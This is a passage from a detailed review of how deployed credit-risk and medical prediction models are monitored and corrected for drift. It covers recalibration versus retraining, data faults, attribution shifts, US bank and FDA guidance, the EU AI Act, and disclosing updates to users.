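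The cost measure counts a recalibration as 1, a retraining as 5 and both together as 6. DTRC's one retraining and two recalibrations should therefore total 7, not 12. The extra 5 may come from training the first model, which was not counted for the other policies. With a total of 7, DTRC's cost would be 84 per cent lower than that of yearly retraining, instead of the reported 73 per cent.

More importantly, the measure leaves out the cost of bad predictions, so the cheapest policy is always to do nothing. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) includes that cost and recommends retraining when

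probability of a real shift > cost of an unnecessary update / cost of leaving a shifted model in place

If an unnecessary update costs £50,000 and a year with an outdated model costs £200,000, a bank should retrain once it thinks a real shift is more than 25 per cent likely. It could use the same calculation to decide whether the extra 0.02 of AUROC from yearly retraining is worth 33 more units of cost.

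Rahman and Tabassum chose DTRC's thresholds with hindsight, using drift scores and performance from the same nine years on which they tested it. They also assumed that each year's outcomes were known by the end of that year. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which a monitoring loop did not beat periodic retraining. Under the kinds of drift that made the model worse, the best policies changed only the decision threshold.

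### An audit that looked behind a stable AUROC

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) used the same loan data to identify the kind of change before choosing a correction. They call a recorded default a proxy label because it stands in for a borrower's creditworthiness, which nobody observes directly.

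The researchers trained three types of model on loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The recorded default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent, and the models' expected calibration error was between 0.071 and 0.081, above the limit of 0.05 the researchers had set in advance. Someone monitoring only AUROC would have left the models alone, because it rose slightly for all three, from 0.652 to 0.659 for the boosted trees.

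To find out why, they shifted all the log-odds by one amount, chosen so that the average prediction matched the actual default rate in 2016. The calibration error fell to between 0.005 and 0.029. If much of the error had remained, a simple change in the default rate would have been a poor explanation. No lender could have used this correction when it issued the loans, because the default rate became known only later. But if one shift removes most of the error, a lender has good reason to build a recalibration that it can use, perhaps from early missed payments, before retraining the model.

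This test is not enough, because a single shift can fix calibration and still misprice every loan, as in the variable-rate example above. The protocol therefore also includes training a new model on 2016 loans and comparing it with the old one on other 2016 loans. The new model's AUROC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, which is evidence against a large change in how the inputs relate to default. Another check tests whether each input's own association with default has changed more than it would by chance.

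Shoeibi and colleagues fixed the cut-offs and seven rules for interpreting the results before running the tests, so they could not adjust either to fit a preferred conclusion. Four of the rules cover the main patterns.

| Pattern | Interpretation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Stable AUROC, little gain from a new model, stable associations | No strong evidence of concept drift | Routine monitoring |
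| Poor calibration that a single shift mostly fixes | Change in the default rate or the scale of the probabilities | Validate a usable recalibration before retraining |
| Stable AUROC, but a large gain from a new model or unstable associations | Possible concept drift in part of the data | Recalibrate and investigate |
| Calibration still poor after the shift, and a large gain from a new model | Possible change in both the default rate and the relation | Retrain or escalate |

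The loans from 2016 matched the second pattern. The researchers added the suggested responses later and have not tested whether they lead to better decisions.

The other three rules depend on whether the tests can detect concept drift. To check this, the researchers altered 1.5, 4.6 and 9.2 per cent of the 2016 outcomes to change how they related to debt and credit score. Only the largest change produced a clear response, and only the random forests consistently exceeded the detection threshold. The audit could therefore miss concept drift that affects 4.6 per cent of borrowers.

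It also can't explain the rise in the default rate. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when it was compiled. Suppose that, of 100 recent loans, 15 have defaulted, 45 have been repaid early and 40 are still being repaid on schedule. Without those 40, the default rate appears to be 15 out of 60, or 25 per cent. If something like this happened with the 2016 loans, a lender that recalibrated to the recorded rate would overcharge new borrowers. Shoeibi and colleagues say the data cannot show whether it did. The same doubt applies to the later years of the DTRC experiment.

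The two approaches would also treat the 2016 loans differently. DTRC's calibration alarm goes off at an error of 0.0937, so the loans' errors of 0.071 to 0.081 would not trigger it. Depending on the drift score, the rule would call for either no action or retraining, but not for recalibration alone, which the audit suggests trying first. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models and calculated calibration error somewhat differently.

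### Faults that neither correction repairs

Suppose a software update makes the bank record monthly income as annual income. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for income rises to nearly 1. Income is one of DTRC's five numeric inputs, so this adds about 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.10, to the drift score. The upper threshold is about 0.05, so the bank retrains its model on the wrong incomes. A smaller fault could trigger neither recalibration nor retraining. If the statistic for the credit score rises to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the drift score is only 0.025, below the lower threshold of about 0.03.

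Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) treat such faults separately in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* because a corrupted input doesn't change the relation the model should learn. Their system needs no outcomes to check for missing values, values that have stopped changing, and averages far outside their normal range. If it finds corruption while testing a new model, it restores the old one and blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while. It can also alert staff when it detects drift but has too few outcomes to retrain safely. A new model must pass a test on a fifth of the cases, then another on all of them.

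These safeguards did not beat simple retraining overall. On 13 data streams, policies that retrained frequently did best when retraining required few resources. In the hardest corruption test, the check caught only 0.5 per cent of the corrupted cases. The system scored about 25,800 points lower than retraining at every drift alarm, with one point awarded for each correct prediction across 539,383 cases. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller training samples their system used and the type of model. The test may also have favoured simple retraining because the corruption never ended, so a model trained on corrupted inputs kept receiving them. If a bank retrained on faulty income data and repaired the feed a week later, it would be left with a model fitted to the wrong incomes.

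Sometimes the data are missing permanently. In 2008, the UK fertility regulator stopped asking on its forms how long a couple had been infertile and whether the woman had been pregnant before. The IVF model uses both answers, so Ratna and colleagues had to estimate them from older records, which may also have contributed to the low calibration slope. The lasting solutions are to collect the answers again or to build a model that doesn't need them.

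DTRC also treats its measurements as exact. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) allows for sampling error by checking the outcomes of a random sample of recent cases and calculating an upper limit for the error rate. The controller may choose a simple correction such as recalibration only while that limit is below a target. Otherwise it hands cases to people and moves towards rollback or retraining. The sample has to be large. If the observed error rate is 6 per cent and the target is 10, a single check at 95 per cent confidence needs about 940 outcomes under a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality), and repeated checks need more.

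### Adding attributions to the rule

None of DTRC's signals is an attribution, so the rule cannot detect when a correction changes how inputs contribute to a prediction. Recalibrating the intercept leaves every input's contribution to the log-odds unchanged, and recalibrating the slope multiplies all the contributions by the same number. The contributions do change when measured in percentage points of risk, and their order can change too. Retraining can even reverse the direction of an input's contribution. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports three updates to a model of complications after lung surgery.

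| Version | Coefficient for open-chest surgery | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.497 | 0.694 |
| New intercept | +0.497 | 0.695 |
| New intercept and slope | +0.666 | 0.695 |
| All coefficients revised | −0.917 | 0.703 |

All three updates passed a calibration test. Revising the coefficients barely improved the ranking, but it changed open-chest surgery from a factor that raised the predicted risk to one that lowered it. A surgeon who relied on the model's explanations would need to know that. If recalibration is enough, it has the further advantage of keeping the explanations stable.

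An attribution signal would not help much with the choice between recalibration and retraining, because a frozen model's attributions barely respond to label shift or pure concept drift. Attributions could be more useful before any correction, when a sudden change in one input's attributions could prompt an engineer to check that input's data. If the inputs drift but the attributions don't, the bank could postpone retraining unless outcomes show a problem. After retraining, the bank could hold back the new version if the main reason for the decision changed for too many applicants.

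To add such a signal, the bank would need the fixed settings and the noise floor described earlier, as well as evidence that the signal improves decisions. It could replay several years of past loans by quarter and compare doing nothing, recalibrating, retraining and repairing any known data fault in each one. The best action is the one with the lowest total of losses on later loans and the cost of the action itself. The bank could then check whether a rule with attributions chooses that action more often than a rule based only on input checks and outcomes. It should set the thresholds on the earlier years and test them on the later ones. The DTRC experiment is too small for this, because its nine yearly windows allow only eight decisions that affect a later year.

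## What US bank supervisors, the FDA and the EU AI Act ask for

A bank chooses the signals, thresholds and corrections in its monitoring rule, but regulators limit that choice to different degrees. In the United States, bank supervisors describe how a bank should monitor its models, but since April 2026 they no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from that description. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve updates to medical software before anyone knows whether they will be needed. The European Union's AI Act will require the companies behind some models to monitor them in use and reassess them after certain changes.

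### The 2011 guidance for US banks

For fifteen years, the main guidance on models for US banks was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. In it, the OCC (2011) told banks to review each model at least once a year. It also described how to use the spread of outcomes around predictions to set limits on acceptable error, and said that a bank should redevelop a model if outcomes fell consistently outside those limits.

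Suppose the bank's default model predicts that 5 per cent of 2,000 new borrowers, or 100 people, will default. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall between about 81 and 119 in 95 per cent of years. The bank would then need to explain a year with 125 defaults, and to replace the model after several such years in a row. But borrowers all live through the same recessions, so the bank would need a wider range.

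The OCC also asked for several kinds of check, because some tests are better for measuring how well a model ranks cases (AUROC) and others for measuring how accurate its forecasts are (calibration). The Lending Club loans of 2016 illustrate why a bank needs to check both.

Banks can carry out two of the monitoring practices in the 2011 guidance, process verification and benchmarking, without waiting for borrowers to default. In process verification, the bank checks that its inputs are still accurate and complete and that nobody has changed the code without approval. This should catch errors such as monthly incomes recorded as annual ones. In benchmarking, the bank compares its model with another model or with outside data, such as a credit bureau's. The bank should investigate discrepancies, which may come from errors in the benchmark rather than the model.

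The bank should also analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. Suppose loan officers overturn 200 refusals in a year, and the model had predicted an average default risk of 12 per cent for those applicants. If only 4 per cent of them default, the officers are probably using information that the model lacks. The OCC treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a common sign that a model needs revision.

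Overrides are the closest thing in the 2011 guidance to a signal based on explanations. An officer who reads "low income" on the file of a well-paid applicant will probably overrule the model, and a rise in such overrides could reveal a fault in the explanations as well as in the predictions. However, the bank learns the outcome only when an officer overrides the model to accept an applicant, not when an officer overrides it to refuse one.

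After adjusting a model, the bank was supposed to compare both versions with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed further changes before it replaced the original. The supervisors were concerned with performance, but this test also prevents changes in explanations caused by updates that don't improve performance. For example, it would have blocked the earlier switch from version A of the credit model to version B, which changed an applicant's main reason from income to deposits without improving accuracy.

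### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, markets or the relevance of the data may have changed. A good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. How often and how broadly a bank monitors a model depends on the model, the available data and how much the bank relies on the model to make decisions.

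The agencies refer to the bank's own performance thresholds and set no numerical ones. They write that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" if errors are material or if results stay outside the bank's thresholds. They also mention overlays, which are adjustments that a bank makes to a model's output without changing the model. The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most after a drift alarm.

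| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Results persistently outside the limits | The bank should redevelop the model | The bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Overrides by staff | Record and analyse them | No mention |
| Disagreement with a benchmark | Investigate it | Benchmarking is one way to assess a model's design |
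| A changed model | Validate material changes, and test old and new versions against outcomes | Timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes |

The new wording is partly an improvement because it gives recalibration the same standing as redevelopment, and recalibration is sometimes all a model needs. But neither text helps a bank choose between the corrections, and the 2026 text gives it fewer prompts to look for problems. A bank could leave a model unchecked for two years and still be following the new guidance if it considers the model unimportant.

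The agencies mention interpretability once, in a passage on whether a model's design is sound. A validator can compare a simple scorecard with economic theory, but a model made of 500 decision trees has no theory to examine. For such models, the Federal Reserve suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A validator might use attributions to check that higher debt raises the predicted risk and that the model doesn't rely heavily on an input such as place of birth.

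The guidance does not ask anybody to repeat this check once the model is in use, but a bank could include it in its monitoring, because the agencies suggest regularly assessing a model's known limitations. If the validator records that the model depends heavily on card use, which customers can change quickly, the monitoring team has a reason to measure that dependence every quarter. Tracking changes in attributions only for known weaknesses like this one should cause fewer false alarms than watching every input.

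Vendors' models are harder to check in this way. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to monitor a model it buys and compare the model's output with outcomes, but acknowledges that the bank may never receive the code, data or method. The bank could still compute Shapley values if the vendor lets it run the model on test inputs.

### Limits on the guidance and on its reach

The agencies write that the 2026 guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not complying with it. In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule on 10 September 2026 that defines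 an unsafe or unsound practice. To act against a bank that ignored a drift alarm for a year, an examiner would have to show that the bank's conduct met that definition or broke a law, such as the requirement to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, warns banks not to read too much into the word "guidance". It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The finding is weak evidence that examiners could enforce the new text, because the Act determines which documents an agency must submit to Congress, and its definition of a rule includes non-binding statements. The article's more practical argument is that examiners will ask about monitoring whatever the text is called.

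The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies make an exception for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, so a bank with $20 billion that makes most of its loans through complex models may still find it relevant. Most small banks can follow their own procedures.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported on 12 June that the request was still only planned, although examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. The agencies do not appear to have published the request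 by the end of November 2026.

The OCC has partly filled the gap by itself. On 4 November 2026, it published a framework to help its examiners evaluate "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). The framework has 16 components, including performance monitoring, testing and human oversight. It applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers other models. The bank's default model, which is built from decision trees, would stay under the April guidance. If the bank used a language model to write its refusal letters, however, an examiner could apply the framework to the letters.

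The framework gives explanations a more definite role than the April guidance does. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework suggests scoring each use of AI on several factors to decide how strict the controls should be. One factor is whether somebody can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. A bank could repeat this test after every update, but it would not detect a change from one usable explanation to another.

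The framework creates no new duties either. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that its language is largely permissive, with many sentences about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that the framework encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give notice before making material changes to a model. Requiring notice would be useful for any bought model, because a bank that doesn't know about a vendor's update cannot tell its effects from those of a change among the bank's customers.

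### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation to sell many kinds of medical device in the United States, including some software, and may need a new one if it later changes the device significantly. This can delay a correction for drift, leaving the model to give poor predictions while the manufacturer prepares an application and the FDA reviews it. The FDA aims to decide on 510(k) submissions, the most common route to market, within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions.

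A predetermined change control plan avoids this delay. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the manufacturer can make changes the FDA has already approved instead of seeking separate authorisation for each significant one. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025.

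According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the risk reaches 20 per cent. The manufacturer's plan might contain the following.

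| Part of the plan | Example for the sepsis software |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Adjust the intercept and slope of the predicted risk, leaving the inputs and their weights alone |
| Method | Start when the calibration error on the latest 2,000 patients exceeds 0.03. Test the new version on 1,000 other patients, and release it only if the error falls in every age group |
| Impact assessment | Estimate how many patients will gain or lose an alert, and what harm could follow |

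The last part matters even for a simple recalibration. Suppose sepsis has become less common, and the correct odds are half of what the model predicts. Recalibration then lowers a patient's score of 25 per cent to about 14 per cent. The ranking of patients stays the same, but everyone whose old score was between 20 and 33 per cent now falls below the hospital's 20 per cent cut-off and no longer triggers an alert. Fewer alerts may be right if the hospital chose the cut-off by weighing missed cases against false alarms. But if it chose the cut-off to catch nine out of ten sepsis cases on the old scores, the recalibrated software may miss too many.

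The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a recalibrated version that fails its tests. Adding a blood test as a new input, or using the software on children, would go beyond the planned change and may need a new submission. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling, duties under the manufacturer's quality system, and when a change still requires a submission.

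The FDA's guidance is a set of recommendations, and manufacturers do not have to have a plan. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can change the model without a new application only by following it. This gives the plan more force than a bank's monitoring rule, which the bank can rewrite to avoid acting on an alarm. However, the manufacturer must guess in advance which kinds of drift will occur. A plan written for label shift does not help if doctors start treating patients earlier and this changes the relation between symptoms and sepsis.

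A plan deals mainly with the changes a manufacturer may make, and doesn't settle how manufacturers in general should measure performance in hospitals. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on this, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer evaluation. The request imposed no duties, and its questions suggest that the FDA had not yet chosen a method of its own.

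### Monitoring and modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include models that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not models that detect financial fraud, so the bank's default model would count as high-risk and its card-fraud model would not. The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own default model is therefore both.

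The duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if somebody later significantly changes its design. This gives lenders some reason to avoid changing old models. If a lender's model for predicting loan defaults drifts in 2028, a new intercept would hardly count as a significant design change, but a full retraining with new inputs might.

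Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for such plans by 2 February 2026. In its November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, the Commission asked to issue guidance instead. The Act does not name a drift measure or a threshold, so the provider has to choose a measure, such as the population stability index or the calibration error.

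Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following EU financial rules on internal governance. The information matters because deployers often see outcomes first. If a software company sells 30 banks a model that predicts loan defaults, only the banks know which borrowers have stopped paying.

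The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Using the default model to screen tenants, for example, would alter its purpose.

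Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. For credit models, the provider does the assessment itself, so the bank would not wait for a regulator's permission. A medical device in a high enough risk class usually needs an outside body to assess it. The same article exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined plans.

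It is less clear how the exemption applies to a model that engineers refit once a year, because such a model doesn't learn between updates. The bank can probably rely on the definition of a substantial modification instead. A change that the bank planned in the original assessment doesn't meet the definition's first condition, whether or not the system learns continuously. The bank should therefore describe in that assessment the recalibrations and retrainings it expects and the tests they must pass.

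An unplanned recalibration is harder to classify. Suppose defaults double, and the bank makes the predicted probabilities accurate again by changing the intercept. The bank could argue that this has not affected compliance, because the model now meets the accuracy requirement as well as it did originally. But the definition refers to compliance being affected, and does not specify that it must get worse. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and this example would be useful there.

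Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A small bank that retrains a vendor's model on its own customers' data might therefore become responsible for the technical documentation of a system it did not build. The bank would be safer asking the vendor to include local retraining in the original assessment.

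### One recalibration under the three sets of rules

The table compares three cases in which an alarm shows that the outcome rate has changed and a team corrects the model by adjusting its intercept. The first column covers a model that a US bank uses to decide on ordinary loans, the second covers the sepsis software, and the third covers a high-risk credit model in the EU after December 2027.

| | US bank guidance | FDA | EU AI Act |
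|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Whoever the bank's own policy names | The manufacturer | The provider, with information from deployers |
| What is recorded | The finding, the response and any exceptions, if the bank follows the guidance | The change and its test results, in the quality system | The change, in the technical documentation, and monitoring data |
| Whether new approval is needed | No, but the bank may validate the model again | No, if the authorised plan covers the change. Otherwise, possibly a new submission | No, if the bank planned the change. Otherwise, a new assessment if the modification is substantial |
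| Possible consequence of a failure | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone, but action is possible over unlawful or unsafe practices | The FDA can treat an unauthorised change as unlawful marketing of a device | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The US bank can make the change fastest because it needs no outside approval. The manufacturer can be almost as fast if it has already written a suitable plan. Without one, it has to judge whether the recalibration is significant enough to need a submission, and the example of the lost alerts shows why it might be. The EU lender has to make a similar judgement, but it can usually carry out any new assessment itself.

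The EU lender and the manufacturer both benefit from planning their corrections before any drift occurs. Thresholds chosen with hindsight, like those in Drift-Triggered Reliability Control, would need testing on data from later years before anyone included them in such a plan.

None of the three sets of rules sets a fixed time limit for detecting drift. A US bank chooses how often to monitor. Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer's plan can specify a trigger for recalibration, but the manufacturer chooses the trigger. In the EU, a provider must monitor continuously enough to judge compliance, but the Act doesn't specify an interval in weeks or months. If default outcomes take a year to arrive, an EU lender could monitor as required and still be correcting for drift that happened a year earlier.

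### A change in explanations as a legal trigger

None of these rules makes a shift in attributions, by itself, a trigger for review or recalibration. For a US bank, an interpretability measure is one way to assess a model's design, and a drop in performance is the usual reason to consider a correction. The FDA's guidance lets a manufacturer set conditions for an update, which could include a limit on changes in explanations, but doesn't require such a limit.

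The AI Act comes closest, because it separately requires that people be able to interpret a system's output. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and requires providers to supply instructions that help deployers do so. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 72 monitoring covers continued compliance with these requirements, so providers cannot monitor accuracy alone.

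But the requirements concern explanations that stop being usable, and attributions can change while explanations remain usable. If more young people apply for loans and short credit histories explain more of the refusals, loan officers can interpret that reason as well as before, so the shift doesn't require the provider to correct anything. The shift is also not a substantial modification, because the definition covers only changes to the system and the model is frozen.

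If the model is retrained but the template that turns its inputs into reasons is not updated, however, the template gives the wrong reasons and officers can no longer interpret the output correctly. A provider that discovers the system no longer complies must correct, withdraw or disable it, even if the model's AUROC and calibration are perfect.

The switch from version A to version B of the credit model falls between these two cases. Both versions give accurate reasons, but if the instructions tell officers that income is the most important input, the bank would have to correct them, because that is no longer true under version B. It is debatable whether the switch also affects compliance enough to require a new assessment. Planning for the switch in the original assessment would avoid that dispute.

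To find out whether loan officers can still interpret the model's output, the bank has to test the officers as well as the model. If it tests 40 officers every quarter and 80 per cent pass, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so a later result of 70 per cent could easily be due to chance. Testing 400 officers would reduce the margin to about 4 points, but few banks could spare so many. A smaller bank could remove some of the noise by pooling several quarters or testing the same officers each time.

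An attribution shift could help the bank decide when to run this test. Its monitoring plan could require the head of credit modelling to test the explanations with loan officers before release if a new version changes the main reason behind the decision for more applicants than ordinary retraining does. Under the AI Act, this requirement would become part of the technical documentation, and an authority could ask for evidence that the bank had followed it. A US bank could adopt the same requirement as internal policy, but the April guidance would give an examiner no ground to criticise a bank that did not.

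## Telling users when an updated model behaves differently

An update can comply with all these rules and still mislead the model's users. Suppose a doctor has learned over several months that a diagnostic model is reliable for young patients but overcautious for old ones. The manufacturer retrains it under an authorised plan, and its AUROC improves. The next elderly patient gets a recommendation that the old version would not have given, and the doctor can't tell whether the update corrected a mistake or introduced one.

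Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even an expert who inspects a model cannot say why its current version and an earlier version give different outputs for the same input.

### Why ordinary explanations do not solve it

A single model can be opaque because it has too many parameters for anyone to follow how it gets from an input to an output. Update opacity concerns the difference between two versions, so explaining only one of them does not remove it. Shapley values from the new version, for example, may show why it estimates a patient's risk at 12 per cent, but not why the old version would have estimated 8 per cent.

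Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations, which explain why one thing happened in one case and something else happened in a similar case. Delta-Audit subtracts the old version's attributions from the new one's, which gives a rough explanation of this kind but requires keeping the old version. The definition applies only when the output changes, so it excludes the retrained credit model that refused the same applicant for a different reason, even though that change would puzzle a loan officer just as much.

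One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling their colleagues, and medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. Hatherley accepts that this can do harm, and cites the confusion among hospital staff when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change in advice, and a single model may affect far more decisions than a colleague does.

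In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe three ways the problem arises. The information may not exist, because nobody logged the change or kept the old version. It may exist but be out of the user's reach, in another department or deep in technical documentation. Or the user may have it but be unable to use it, because it is too technical or too long to read while a patient is waiting. Better record-keeping solves only the first problem.

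### Profiles, levels and the disclosure rule

Ferrario and Hatherley want to tell users about the updates that matter to them without reporting every one. Their proposal starts with a trustworthiness profile, a list of measurable qualities that the provider draws up before deployment, each with a method of measurement. It might include accuracy, robustness to drift, security and how well human oversight works. At time t, the measurements form a vector

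m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t))

A step function L then assigns each vector m(t) to one of a few levels, T(t) = L(m(t)). In the example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the levels change at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system in the top level, while a fall to 0.89 moves it down one level and calls for escalation, such as a corrective fix, a rollback or a new assessment.

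Many updates leave the level unchanged, and the disclosure rule is for these. If t₀ is the date of deployment and tᵢ the date of an update, the provider must tell users about the update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where Δ measures the distance between the two profiles and ε is a threshold set in advance. The simplest distance adds up the absolute changes in all the measurements. This rule would apply to updates too small to count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act.

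Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth score because small fluctuations near a transition point could keep changing a smooth score and cause repeated escalations. This is true if every change in the score leads to a review. But an organisation using a smooth score would presumably set a cut-off for action, which is also a step.

Steps are also unstable at their boundaries. Suppose a hospital measures accuracy on 400 cases a month, and the boundary between two levels is 0.90. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the standard error is about 0.011, and the monthly figure will almost never fall below 0.90 by chance. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.90, the figure will fall below the boundary about half the time, and the system will change level about six times a year even though its accuracy is constant.

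The hospital could reduce this by using two cut-offs, so that the system loses its top level below 0.88 and regains it only above 0.92. In the same example, the system would then change level about once a year. It would also respond more slowly to a real but small decline.

With wide levels, the drawback is that accuracy could fall from 0.89 to 0.69, nearly tripling the error rate, without leaving the middle level. People would then learn of the drop only through the disclosure rule.

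### A stroke model after a scanner upgrade

Ferrario and Hatherley's medical example is a model that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. The model uses brain scans, age, a stroke score and the time since symptoms began. After it has been in use for eight months, new software on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold.

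The updated model performs slightly better overall and stays in the top level. However, it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. Some of what the doctors learned about when to rely on the old version is now wrong.

Ferrario and Hatherley would give different people different amounts of detail.

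| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses using the model | A short banner on the triage screen, with a one-click summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction |
| Managers responsible for governance and risk | A structured summary for local oversight |
| Auditors and reviewers | A full record linking the update to its test results and the reason for it |

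The suggested banner includes the sentence "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." It leaves the direction of the change for the summary, but that is what a doctor with only a few minutes most needs to know. "The model now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75" is just as short and much more useful. Patients aren't on the list of recipients, although Ferrario and Hatherley say elsewhere that disclosure should also serve the people affected.

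They also imagine a review of a case in which, four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps an elderly patient for monitoring instead of arranging a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the model stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Requiring staff to acknowledge a disclosure of the update would create that record.

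Telling the doctor about the update might not have helped the patient. The update made the model recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients, so a doctor who knew this might have been more willing to trust a recommendation to monitor.

### What the rule can miss

The example gives no measurements, so we can't tell whether the disclosure rule would have applied. Suppose the profile contains only AUROC, which rises from 0.91 to 0.92, and calibration error, which falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The distance is 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.10 the provider does not have to disclose the update. If the profile also includes the share of patients over 75 whom the model recommends for transfer, and this rises from 30 to 42 per cent, the distance is 0.14 and the provider must disclose the update. The rule therefore requires disclosure in this case only if the provider added that share to the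 profile before the update.

Even then, opposite changes can cancel out. If the recommendation switches from transfer to monitoring for 10 per cent of elderly patients and the other way for another 10 per cent, the transfer rate stays the same, but 20 per cent of elderly patients get a different recommendation. The provider could detect this by running both versions on the same stored patient records and counting the recommendations that differ.

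It would be better to compare each update with the last version that users were told about than with the original deployment. Comparing with the original does catch gradual change. If four updates each raise the transfer rate for elderly patients by three percentage points, none is large by itself, but after the fourth the distance is 0.12 and exceeds the threshold. However, a fifth update that changes nothing would also require a disclosure, because the model is still far from the original. An update that restored the original rate would require none, although doctors used to the higher rate would see it drop by 12 points.

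Ferrario and Hatherley leave the dimensions and thresholds to providers and deployers because, they argue, no single choice suits every system. As a safeguard, the provider must document and justify its choices in the conformity assessment. If it decides that an update is too small to disclose, it is responsible for that decision, and reviewers can check it later. This would help an investigator after an accident. But a provider that wants to avoid worrying its customers still has a reason to set a high threshold, so a hospital would do well to negotiate the threshold before it buys the system.

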